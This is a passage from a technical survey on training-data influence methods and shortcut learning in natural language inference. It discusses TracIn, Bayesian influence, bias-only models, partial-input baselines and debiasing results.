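Bae and colleagues conclude that the damped formula instead estimates how the model would change if it fitted one example less well while its weights and other predictions stayed close to their current values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models.

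The new interpretation doesn't require a fully trained model, so researchers can apply the damped formula to every checkpoint. Each resulting value describes how sensitive the model is to a training example at that checkpoint, not what the example contributed to the final result.

### Adding up gradient products over checkpoints

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called TracIn. Each time the model trains on example $i$, the loss on example $j$ goes up or down a little. The influence of $i$ on $j$ is the sum of these changes, with reductions counted as positive and increases as negative. If the model trains on one example at a time, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on $j$.

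Recording every update is impractical, so they approximate the sum from $k$ checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(i,j)\approx\sum_{c=1}^{k}\eta_c\,\nabla\ell_i(w_c)\cdot\nabla\ell_j(w_c).$$

The product is positive if a gradient step on $i$ also lowers the loss on $j$. Examples with a positive total are proponents of $j$, and those with a negative total are opponents. Computing these totals does not require inverting a Hessian or assuming that the model has converged.

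A small calculation suggests what the terms would look like for a shortcut. In the two-part network from the section on when the shortcut fades, the margin is $\gamma_c+\gamma_s$ on an aligned example and $\gamma_c-\gamma_s$ on a conflicting one. Suppose that each part has a single weight whose square is its contribution, as in a two-layer network whose layers have equal weights. The product of the two examples' gradients is then

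$$4\,p_a\,p_c\,(\gamma_c-\gamma_s),$$

where $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the two examples' pulls on the weights. The table uses the best shortcut margins for $q=0.9$ from the same section:

| Core margin | Shortcut margin | Pull of aligned example | Pull of conflicting example | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.79 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.07 | 0.64 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.04 | 0.33 | +0.03 |
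| 4 | 1.12 | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.004 |

At first, a training step on the aligned example makes the model worse on the conflicting example, because it strengthens the shortcut more than the core feature. The effect changes sign once the core margin exceeds the shortcut margin, which is also when the model starts to classify the conflicting example correctly. In a linear model, the effect could never change sign, because its sign depends only on the inputs.

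With equal learning rates, the four terms add up to about −0.86, so TracIn would classify the aligned example as an opponent, and the total would hide the change. With only the last two checkpoints, the total would be +0.04 and the example would be a proponent. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) warns that the checkpoint version depends heavily on which checkpoints the researcher selects. Lee and colleagues also warn that contributions from different stages can cancel out.

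The separate terms do contain information about timing. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and used each example's influence on itself to look for the mislabelled ones. The highest-ranked examples included more mislabelled deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more mislabelled trucks at epoch 150, probably because the network learned different classes at different times. They also found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small by the end.

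According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the checkpoint version gives identical examples the same score, while the original version almost certainly gives them different ones. The checkpoint version therefore shows how an example's effect would vary with the stage of training, but not the steps at which the model was actually trained on it.

### Leaving an example out of one step

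*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) compares two training runs that start from the same weights and use the same batches, except that one example is missing from the second run. The example's influence at each step is the difference between the two runs' weights at that step.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, instead remove the example from a single step $t$ and leave it in the rest of the run. The resulting change in the final loss on $j$ is approximately

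$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell_j(w_T)^\top\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]\nabla\ell_i(w_t).$$

The right-hand gradient is the contribution missing from the update at step $t$. The product in the middle carries the resulting difference in parameters through all the later updates, where $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $k$. Each update shrinks this difference in directions where the loss curves steeply upwards and leaves it almost unchanged where the loss is flat.

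The two definitions agree if the model sees each example only once, but otherwise they can differ greatly. In the one-weight model, leaving a conflicting example out of one step moves the weight slightly, but later updates bring it back to 2.94. Leaving the same example out of every step moves the final weight by 0.22.

Wang and colleagues tested their estimates on a small network that classified handwritten digits. After three epochs, the estimates correlated strongly with the results of actual retraining, both when an example was missing from only the last epoch and when it was missing from all three. The classical influence function gives the same estimate in both cases, and its correlation with the retraining results was very weak.

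Wang and colleagues then trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, on 1% of a large text collection. Batches from the very beginning of training strongly affected the final model. Those that followed had only a weak influence for a long period, and then influence rose gradually towards the end. They think the weak period is partly because an example matters less to the final model if many similar ones come later.

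This suggests that an early aligned example should have little effect of its own on the final model, because thousands of later aligned examples teach the same cue. A rare type of conflicting example should keep more of its effect, because fewer similar examples follow it. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and their formula describes ordinary gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser.

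### Influence as a covariance of losses

Lee and colleagues want to know how influence itself changes over training, and for this they need a measure that works at any checkpoint. They use the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted to individual checkpoints. It replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution, the posterior, in which weights that fit the training data better are more likely. The influence of $i$ on $j$ is the rate at which the average loss on $j$ changes as $i$ gets more weight, and this equals a negative covariance:

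$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j)=\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the weight of example $i$ in the training loss.

To estimate it, the researchers start from a checkpoint and repeatedly update the weights. Each step follows the training gradient, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. They record the losses on $i$ and $j$ along the way. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive and the influence is negative, which means that giving $i$ more weight in training lowers the loss on $j$. This method doesn't require the Hessian, and for models that meet the classical assumptions, its result approaches the classical influence function as the amount of data grows.

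The prediction that influence changes over time comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models with flat directions in their loss. After $n$ examples, a region of weights with loss $L$ per example and complexity $\lambda$ has a free energy of about $nL+\lambda\log n$, and the posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. The posterior can therefore concentrate on a simple solution with a higher loss at first, then move to a more complex one with a lower loss as $n$ grows. The compression account by Marty and colleagues has the same structure, with description length in place of free energy.

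During such a transition, the posterior covers two phases, $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\underbrace{\pi_U\mathrm{Cov}_U(\ell_i,\ell_j)+\pi_V\mathrm{Cov}_V(\ell_i,\ell_j)}_{\text{within phases}}+\underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}}.$$

Here $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in phase $U$, and the other $\mu$ terms are defined similarly. The first part averages the influences within the two phases, which can differ. The second part arises because the model may be in either phase, and examples that gain from the transition and examples that lose from it have opposing effects.

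Lee and colleagues derive two predictions. Influence can change sign, either because the two phases have different internal influences or because the between-phase part temporarily outweighs them. Influence can also peak at the transition, because $\pi_U\pi_V$ is largest when both phases are equally likely. The peak should be highest for the examples whose losses differ most between the phases.

### An aligned and a conflicting example at the transition

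The following numbers are invented to show what the theory would imply for a shortcut. Suppose a network is equally likely to be in a shortcut phase or a core phase, with these average losses:

| Example | Loss in shortcut phase | Loss in core phase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Conflicting | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The between-phase part of the covariance is $0.25\times(-0.2)\times2.0=-0.1$. Influence is the negative of the covariance, so it is $+0.1$, which means that giving the aligned example more weight worsens the model's performance on the conflicting one.

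The harm arises because the aligned example has a slightly lower loss in the shortcut phase. Doubling that example's weight raises the probability of the phase from 50% to about 55%. The average loss on the conflicting example then rises from 1.3 to about 1.4.

If the shortcut phase has a probability of 99% or 1%, the same calculation gives only $-0.004$. Suppose that within each phase the two examples help each other slightly, with a covariance of 0.05, because both show the same kind of bird. The total covariance is then $-0.05$ at the midpoint and about $+0.046$ well before or after it. Both this calculation and the TracIn one predict a change of sign, but here the aligned example would be harmful only around the transition, while in the TracIn calculation it was harmful from the start until the core feature took over.

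The between-phase covariance of two similar conflicting examples is $0.25\times2.0\times2.0=1.0$. Adding weight to one of them therefore helps the other ten times as much as adding weight to an aligned example harms it.

### A toy task with known stages

Lee and colleagues first tested their predictions on a task whose stages were already well understood. A two-layer linear network learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such networks first learn to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species.

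The influence of the dog on the sparrow changed sign during training. While the network was learning to distinguish animals from plants, training on the dog helped with the sparrow, since both are animals. When the network went on to distinguish mammals from birds, training on the dog hurt its performance on the sparrow. This harm peaked at about the point where the network's internal representations of mammals and birds separated.

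For a shortcut, the order would probably be reversed. A dog and a sparrow fall on the same side of the distinction that the network learns first. An aligned and a conflicting picture of the same kind of bird fall on different sides of it because their backgrounds differ, but they share the core feature, which the network usually learns later.

The researchers checked the toy result by leaving one object out and retraining. The differences in loss over time followed a similar pattern to the Bayesian influence. They had chosen the sampler settings that best matched retraining, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But an exact derivation for linear networks produced similar curves, as did the damped classical formula at successive checkpoints, so the changes of sign are unlikely to be an artefact of the sampler.

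In another test, the researchers removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it did the most harm to what the network learned about the cat around epoch 3,000, roughly when the dog's measured influence was most helpful. Removing it helped most around epoch 6,000, roughly when the measured influence was most harmful. For the sparrow, the critical time came earlier. The researchers measured the loss only while the dog was missing, so this test confirms an immediate effect but not a lasting one.

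### Tokens in language models

Lee and colleagues studied a more realistic case, a version of the language model Pythia with 14 million weights. They measured the influence between tokens (words and word fragments), grouped the tokens by their role in the text, and averaged the influence between groups.

One group consisted of induction tokens, which repeat a pattern from earlier in the text, such as the "Potter" after a second "Harry" when "Harry Potter" has already appeared. Helpful influence between these tokens began about 128 updates into training, grew for some 30,000 updates and then weakened. Earlier work had found a similar rise and decline in the part of the network that continues such patterns. Influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training but became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart.

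The best causal evidence comes from a separate experiment with a transformer of 3 million parameters. The researchers multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 updates, starting at a different point in each run. Without this extra weight, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns formed at around update 7,000. Extra weight near the start of training delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly. Between updates 2,000 and 2,500 it made little difference, and after update 4,000 it made the heads form sooner, as early as update 5,000. All the runs began with the same parameters and saw the data in the same order, so the timing of the extra weight must have caused the differences. It is less certain that the same windows would matter for other starting parameters.

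The token measurements are weaker evidence. Kreer and colleagues found that, for an image network, the Bayesian influence function predicted the results of retraining about as well as a leading classical approximation. It did less well when they fine-tuned the 14-million-weight Pythia, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling from a language model's posterior. For their language models, Lee and colleagues also divided each covariance by the spread of the two losses, so this measure can change because the spread changes.

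In theory, the between-phase part exists only if the distribution covers both phases, but the sampler used for the measurement stays close to one checkpoint. If the pull towards that checkpoint is strong, the samples may never reach the other phase, and a measured peak would then need another explanation. Lee and colleagues name the link between Bayesian learning and actual gradient descent as the main theoretical gap.

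### No direct test on a known shortcut

None of these experiments involved a shortcut that competes with a core feature. The closest work is *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024), which used influence functions to search for conflicting examples. An example's self-influence is its estimated effect on its own loss. It should be high for a conflicting example, because training on the rest of the data mostly leads the model to get that example wrong.

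Self-influence measured at the end of training was poor at identifying conflicting examples. On coloured digits, Waterbirds and two other datasets, fewer than a quarter of the examples with the highest self-influence were conflicting in most cases. Jung and colleagues repeated the calculation throughout training on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a type of image corruption as the shortcut, and found that precision fell substantially. They think this happens because the model gradually learns the core features, which conflicting examples share with aligned ones. They therefore recommend measuring self-influence after about five epochs.

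Measuring too early also hurts their method, which gave poorer results after one epoch than after three to eleven. The one-weight model behaves the same way. All examples start with equal self-influence, but once the weight settles, a conflicting example has $(0.95/0.05)^2=361$ times as much as an aligned one. That model never learns a core feature, so it can't reproduce the later decline.

Jung and colleagues show that, when the data contain a known shortcut, an influence score can depend strongly on the stage of training. But they used the scores to find conflicting examples, and did not measure whether aligned examples help or harm conflicting ones at each stage. No published study seems to have measured this.

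The short-window experiment could test the predicted change of sign. Researchers could plant a shortcut, remove a small group of aligned examples for a few hundred updates at different points in training, and measure the loss on new conflicting examples. If the prediction is correct, removing the group while the network is learning the core feature should lower that loss, and removing it much later should raise it slightly. The later effect may be hard to detect because the gradient product in the TracIn calculation was about 200 times smaller at the last checkpoint than at the first.

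## Bias-only models as diagnostic probes

A simpler way to look for a shortcut's effect is to train a second model that can learn little except the shortcut. This bias-only model's answers show what the cue alone would predict for each example. If the main model makes the same mistakes, it may be using the same cue. Comparing the two models at each checkpoint could show when the main model starts or stops using it.

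### How to build one

The most common method is to hide part of the input. In NLI, researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It can't check whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, so if it does better than always choosing the most common label, the wording of the hypothesis must help predict the label. For FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) uses a model that is given only the claim.

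A model that sees only the hypothesis can't detect word overlap, which is a relation between the two sentences. For this cue, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave a model only hand-made features. Three record whether each of the cues in HANS is present: full word overlap and its two narrower versions. The others are the amount of overlap and a measure of how similar BERT's representations of the two sentences are. The similarity measure is less clearly a shortcut, because similarity of meaning is also relevant to the task.

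Researchers can also give the model the full input but limit what it can learn, either by making the network small or by training it briefly on a few examples. They then don't need to know the shortcut in advance, but they have to assume that such a model learns it first.

### How much the hypothesis gives away

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that works with single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without the premise, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. It reached 53.9% on MNLI, and 52.3% on genres not in the training data. Always choosing the most common label would give about 35%. Cosma and colleagues got 71.7% on SNLI and 61.4% on MNLI with RoBERTa.

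Part of the difference comes from the strength of the classifier. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) compared two classifiers on the same version of SNLI. Naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, predicted the correct label for 64% of the hypotheses, and BERT did so for 72%. Any one classifier's accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels.

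In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer are entailed. Gururangan and colleagues found length less informative in MNLI, possibly because its genres are varied.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports a much lower figure for SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million weights. The figure is 57.7% in the text but 45.8% in the table of results. Both are well below what fastText achieved, so this model probably missed much of the information in the hypotheses. It may not have trained for long enough, since the table lists 0.2 hours for it and 3.2 hours for the model trained on both sentences.

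Such cues also appear in hypotheses written by GPT-4 rather than crowd workers. The 2024 paper's classifiers, trained on SNLI, scored higher on these hypotheses (82% for Naive Bayes and 88% for BERT) than on SNLI itself.

### A briefly trained BERT

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, planted a cue in MNLI to test whether BERT picks up a shortcut first. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the training pairs, with a different number for each label. The number matched the correct label in a fraction $q$ of these pairs, with $q$ set to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 or 0.6 in four versions of the data.

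In every version, after training on only a small fraction of the data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on test pairs with the correct number and fell to almost zero on pairs with a wrong one. The effect was stronger at higher $q$. Guessing would give about 33%, so a score near zero means that almost every prediction depended on the number.

A checkpoint from this early period makes a poor bias-only model, however, because its predictions have low confidence. After one epoch on 5,000 examples, BERT typically gave its preferred label a probability of only about 0.4. Utama and colleagues got more confident predictions by training for three epochs on 2,000 examples:

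| Test pairs | 5,000 examples, 1 epoch | 2,000 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Number matches the label | 93% | 98% |
| Number points to a wrong label | 5% | 8% |
| No number | 40% | 61% |

The model trained for three epochs is more confident, but it has learned more than the number. Without the number (last row), it is still right 61% of the time, while the model trained for one epoch does little better than guessing. Whatever else it learned about MNLI could be a natural shortcut or part of the task.

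Ordinary data has no planted number to check the model against, so Utama and colleagues used two rules to choose how many examples and epochs to train on. The model had to correctly classify roughly 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen, and it had to assign a probability above 0.9 to more than 90% of its predictions. The rules led to three epochs on 2,000 examples for MNLI and four epochs on 500 examples for the easier task of recognising duplicate questions.

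They then trained ten such models on MNLI with different random seeds. To see which cues the models had learned, they divided the validation pairs according to whether a simple classifier got them right:

| Simple classifier based on | BERT's accuracy where it is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

The models picked up both cues fairly consistently, apart from one that learned nothing and kept guessing. But a model that used only the hypothesis cue would get almost none of the pairs right that the simple classifier gets wrong. These models got about half of those pairs right, so they did not rely on that cue alone.

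### Three words and 97% accuracy

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, restrict the input much further. They train BERT on the whole training set for 12 epochs and use an attribution method to find the three words in each example that contribute most to the correct label's score. A single-layer network then receives only BERT's representations of those words. After one epoch on 2,000 MNLI examples, this network labelled 97.25% of other MNLI examples correctly. On FEVER, it reached 95.68% after training on 3,000 examples.

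Li, Tang and colleagues conclude that the network measures shortcuts well. But three words are very unlikely to be enough for 97% accuracy, since BERT labels only 84.5% of new MNLI pairs correctly even when given both full sentences. The test examples came from the training set, on which BERT had already trained for 12 epochs, and the attribution method selected words that supported the correct label. The choice of words and BERT's representations of them could therefore reveal the label.

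The selected words include the known cues *not*, *no* and *never*, which had the strongest association with contradiction. The list for entailment began with *the*, *and* and *can*, which give little indication of whether one sentence follows from another. A fairer test would choose the words without using the label, on examples that BERT had not trained on.

### Why raw agreement misleads

A main model that doesn't use the shortcut at all can still give the same answer as a bias-only model on most examples. Suppose the main model is right on 90% of examples, the bias-only model is right on 67%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on $0.90\times0.67\approx60\%$ of the examples. With three labels, they also give the same wrong answer on about $0.10\times0.33\times\tfrac12\approx2\%$, so they agree on about 62% in total.

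Over a training run the problem gets worse, because agreement rises with the main model's accuracy. The table follows a main model that never uses the shortcut:

| Main model's accuracy | Agreement with bias-only model | Share of bias-only errors it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 47% | 20% |
| 80% | 57% | 10% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that the model was relying more and more on the shortcut. Cohen's kappa, a widely used correction for chance agreement, doesn't prevent this mistake, because it accounts for how common each label is but not for how accurate the models are. With three equally common labels, the two models in the last row would have a kappa of about 0.43, even though their errors are unrelated.

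It is better to look only at examples on which the bias-only model is confidently wrong. Let $S$ be a set of such examples, none of which either model has trained on. If $b(x)$ is the bias-only model's answer, $f_t(x)$ the main model's answer at checkpoint $t$, and $y$ the correct label, two useful measures are

$$R_t=P\big(f_t(x)=b(x)\mid x\in S\big),\qquad W_t=P\big(f_t(x)=b(x)\mid x\in S,\ f_t(x)\ne y\big).$$

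$R_t$ is the share of the bias-only model's confident errors that the main model repeats. It is 1 for a model that always follows the cue. For an unrelated model with accuracy $a$ and three labels it is $(1-a)/2$, as in the last column of the table, so it can fall just because the main model is getting better. $W_t$ corrects for this by counting only the examples that the main model gets wrong. An unrelated model that spreads its errors evenly has a $W_t$ of 0.5 at any accuracy, and a higher value suggests a shared cue. (With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so $W_t$ is always 1 and only $R_t$ is informative.)

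Even a high $W_t$ does not prove that the main model relies on the cue. Models may confuse entailment with neutral more often than with contradiction, and any two good models will tend to give the same answer on a mislabelled pair, where it is counted as an error. A main model trained on data without the cue, if one is available, would give a better baseline than 0.5.

### What published scores imply

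Accuracy on the examples that a bias-only model gets wrong puts an upper limit on $R_t$, because a model can't repeat an error on an example it gets right. Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading NLI models on SNLI's "Hard" examples, which fastText had labelled wrongly from the hypothesis alone. The best of the three was right on 93.4% of the Easy examples and 72.7% of the Hard ones, so it repeated fastText's errors on at most 27.3% of the Hard examples. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that BERT was right on 80.5% of the Hard examples, so its limit is 19.5%.

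These models still did much worse on the Hard examples than on the rest. Some of that gap may come from the hypothesis cue, and some from examples that are hard for other reasons. The figures also come from different models, each measured after training. The experiment with planted numbers, by contrast, tracked BERT's accuracy within single runs. If BERT's wrong answers were the ones the planted numbers indicated, $R_t$ must have been close to 1 early in training.

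Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues computed the correlation between the main model's loss and the bias-only model's loss across examples, instead of comparing the models' answers. The correlation was lower for debiased models than for ordinary ones. It doesn't automatically rise with accuracy, but it does rise if some examples are difficult for every model, whether or not the models share a cue.

Mathew measured raw agreement with a hypothesis-only model on SNLI. The ordinary model gave the same answer as the hypothesis-only model on 49.85% of examples, and the debiased model did so on 45.00%. If the hypothesis-only model's accuracy was 45.8%, unrelated models would agree with it on about 44% of examples. Agreement above that level would then be about 6 points for the ordinary model and about 1 point for the debiased model, a larger relative drop than in the raw figures.

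The other accuracy in Mathew's paper, 57.7%, can't be correct for the same test examples. The debiased model was right on 89.1% of them, so the two models would both have to be right on at least 46.8%, but they agreed on only 45.00%.

A difference in accuracy can be just as ambiguous, because it doesn't show how much the models' correct answers overlap. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests language models as judges of why AI agents failed, splits this difference into gains (cases the judge gets right and a simple cue-based predictor gets wrong) and losses (the reverse). In the example with accuracies of 90% and 67%, the 23-point difference consists of gains of about 30 points and losses of about 7 if the models' errors are independent. If the main model gets everything right that the bias-only model does, the gains are 23 points and the losses are zero.

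### Success does not show that the full model uses the cue

A hypothesis-only model can learn only from cues in the hypothesis. A model that is also given the premise might learn the same cues, or it might learn to compare the two sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa models trained on SNLI and on a related dataset.

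They chose examples that a simple model or a partial-input model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the context to change the label while keeping the other sentence the same. In one pair, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the new one described her riding it through the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

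RoBERTa was right on about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs, compared with 91% of the ordinary test set. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and get every rewritten pair wrong. RoBERTa did best when a contradiction became an entailment (90%) and worst when a neutral pair became an entailment (42%). Each kind of change had only 50 examples, so the individual figures are uncertain, but 42% is too far from the other scores to be noise alone.

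Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model had learned to use context despite the cues in its training data. The results support this but don't show that the model ignored the cues. Its accuracy was 18 points lower than usual on the rewritten examples, which conflict with the hypothesis cue. For a few examples in the related dataset, the model remained highly confident in the old label.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automate this test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They keep the hypothesis and replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that uses the premise should switch to "neutral". The score is the share of entailment and contradiction predictions that change.

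Models trained on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, scored between 97% and 100%. On MNLI the scores ranged from 47% to 82%, so even the best model kept almost a fifth of its answers after the premise became irrelevant. In five of the six model families, the larger version scored lower on MNLI than the smaller one, which suggests that a bigger model doesn't necessarily rely less on the hypothesis.

The performance of partial-input models did not predict these scores well. On MNLI, such models beat always guessing the most common label by about 20 to 30 points. On reading-comprehension datasets they beat it by 32 to 71 points, yet the full models on those datasets changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

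The two sets of results would be compatible even if they came from the same dataset. A rewritten premise gives the model clear evidence for a new answer, while a random premise gives it almost none. A model could therefore use the premise when it is informative and rely on the hypothesis otherwise.

Swapping premises requires only the model's predictions, so researchers could repeat the test at every checkpoint without training a bias-only model. But the test would miss some shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on word overlap would pass, since random pairs share few words. They also left out SNLI because its captions mention a man or a woman so often that a random premise was truly neutral in only 70% of the pairs they checked.

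### Failure does not show that cues are absent

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset with a trivial shortcut that no model given only one sentence can detect. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the pair always determines the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neutral. Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither word alone helps predict the label. The exclusive-or task from the theory has the same structure, except that here the combination is the shortcut.

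They found a milder case in SNLI. BERT classified 70.1% of examples correctly when given only the hypothesis, and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. With that noun, it solved about 15% of the examples it had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The most similar training examples were contradictions in which children smiled at a camera.

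Feng and colleagues call this a shortcut because the noun looks useless to a human reader, though that is debatable for some of the examples. In another example, the noun was "train", taken from "toy train", and the hypothesis said that a boy was playing with toys. The noun is weak evidence about the premise, so the gain of 4.5 points could come from both hidden shortcuts and a small amount of real inference.

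The same limit applies to any single bias-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that debiasing BERT with a hypothesis-only model did not improve its score on HANS, which tests for a shortcut based on overlap between the two sentences. A main model could stop making a hypothesis-only model's errors and still rely on overlap.

### A weak model can learn part of the task

If a bias-only model has learned something about the core feature, the main model will come to agree with it by learning that feature too. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues warn that a hypothesis-only model's features may include information the task requires. Gururangan and colleagues similarly note that many Easy examples use "animal" where the premise has "dog", and that a model should learn that a dog is an animal.

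Removing the examples that a bias-only model gets right can also introduce a new bias. If researchers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and its absence would become a sign of contradiction. The same reversal affects the set $S$, which consists of the bias-only model's errors. The reversal makes $S$ useful for measuring reliance on the shortcut, but it also means that $S$ is not a fair sample of the task.

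### Which checkpoint of the bias-only model?

The bias-only model also changes as it trains. If researchers compare it with the main model at epoch 1 and again at epoch 5, a change in agreement could come from either model. Using a fixed checkpoint of the bias-only model avoids this, but the choice of checkpoint then determines which shortcut it represents. Shinoda and colleagues' multiple-choice models relied on word overlap at first and later on a single word. Early and late checkpoints would therefore represent different shortcuts, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with both.

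Another problem is that a model that sees only the hypothesis can still memorise the labels of particular examples. Cosma and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only RoBERTa for five epochs on MNLI's validation pairs, and it labelled 86.1% of those pairs correctly. A model trained on the ordinary training set labelled only 61.4% of them correctly. On FEVER the figures were 71.4% and 38.2%. After enough epochs, a bias-only model makes few errors on its own training examples, including those whose labels conflict with the bias.

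Utama and colleagues avoid this by applying their briefly trained model only to examples it was not trained on. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, average the partial-input model's confidence in the correct label over all epochs, so that the early epochs still affect the result. One could also divide the training set into parts and label each part with a bias-only model trained on the others.

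### Partial inputs and training dynamics compared

Reif and Schwartz compared three ways of finding conflicting examples. The first selects the examples on which an ordinary RoBERTa has the lowest average confidence during training, as in a data map. The second applies the same criterion to a model that sees only part of the input. The third groups examples by their internal representations and selects those whose label is rare within their group. They removed the flagged examples from the training set, trained a larger RoBERTa on the rest, and tested it on flagged examples from the validation set.

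| Method | MNLI: full training set | MNLI: flagged examples removed | Duplicate questions: full training set | Duplicate questions: flagged examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dynamics | 59.9% | 51.7% | 59.4% | 49.0% |
| Partial input | 79.7% | 68.2% | 78.6% | 60.3% |
| Grouping | 71.9% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 31.3% |

Removing the same number of random examples made little difference, so the drops come from which examples were removed, not from the smaller training set.

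The examples flagged by training dynamics were the hardest for a fully trained model, yet removing similar examples from the training data reduced performance least. One would expect this if many of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unusual. The larger drops for the other two methods suggest that their examples conflict with cues the model would otherwise follow. However, the scores only compare how difficult the sets are and don't measure how many examples they share.

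A test on HANS supports this reading for the grouping method. After training on all of MNLI, RoBERTa was right on 56.5% of the pairs where overlap suggests the wrong answer. After training without the flagged examples, it was right on only 2.9% of them, while its accuracy stayed at 99.8% on pairs where overlap suggests the right answer. The method had evidently found most of the training examples that keep a model from relying on overlap, even though it was given no information about that cue.

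Reif and Schwartz also put some of the flagged examples back. Returning 20% of them recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but even 70% did not recover all of it. The first few conflicting examples therefore seem to matter most, at least for the final model.

### Large models and agents

Elazar and colleagues also swapped premises for GPT-3, which learned the task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. With no examples, it changed 92.9% of its entailment and contradiction answers on MNLI. The share fell to 66.0% with three examples, one for each label, and to 62.0% with nine, although the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs improved. The examples may have made the model rely more on a cue. GPT-3 may also have seen MNLI's answers during its original training, but that alone would not explain the fall, since the model was the same each time. Flan-T5-XL, a model trained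 on many tasks with instructions, stayed near 99% with or without examples.

The same test works for questions about photographs. BLIP, a model trained on images and text, changed its answer 89.6% of the time when it got a different question, but only 65.1% of the time when it got a different image. Elazar and colleagues describe their models as more attentive to images than to text, but by their own measure BLIP is more attentive to text. Some unchanged answers are correct, because "no" can be the right answer for both images. In their manual check, this was true of 4 of 25 swapped images, too few to explain the whole difference.

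Researchers now apply the same logic to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In some benchmarks, a model must find the step where an agent went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests rules that use only a step's position, such as always choosing the last one. Such rules could be right up to 88% of the time on one agent's failed runs of airline tasks.

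The reason lies in the labels. Replaying the run could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures on that benchmark. Where no such step exists, the labelled step is usually where the agent gave up, which tends to be the last step. Among the failures with a confirmed step, the best score from position alone fell to near chance.

A high score from a position-only model shows that the benchmark contains a position cue, but not whether a model that judges the runs follows it. To test this, *Auditing Failure Attribution* edits a run so that one cue moves while the error stays in place. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must have caused the change.

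## What debiasing methods reveal about timing

Debiasing methods train a network to rely less on a shortcut. Most assume something about when the shortcut acts, such as that the network learns it within the first few epochs, or that one bias-only model can represent it throughout training. How well a method works is therefore indirect evidence about its assumption. But a method can also succeed for reasons its designers did not have in mind, so the most informative experiments change only the timing.

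### Early mistakes as a guide to conflicting examples

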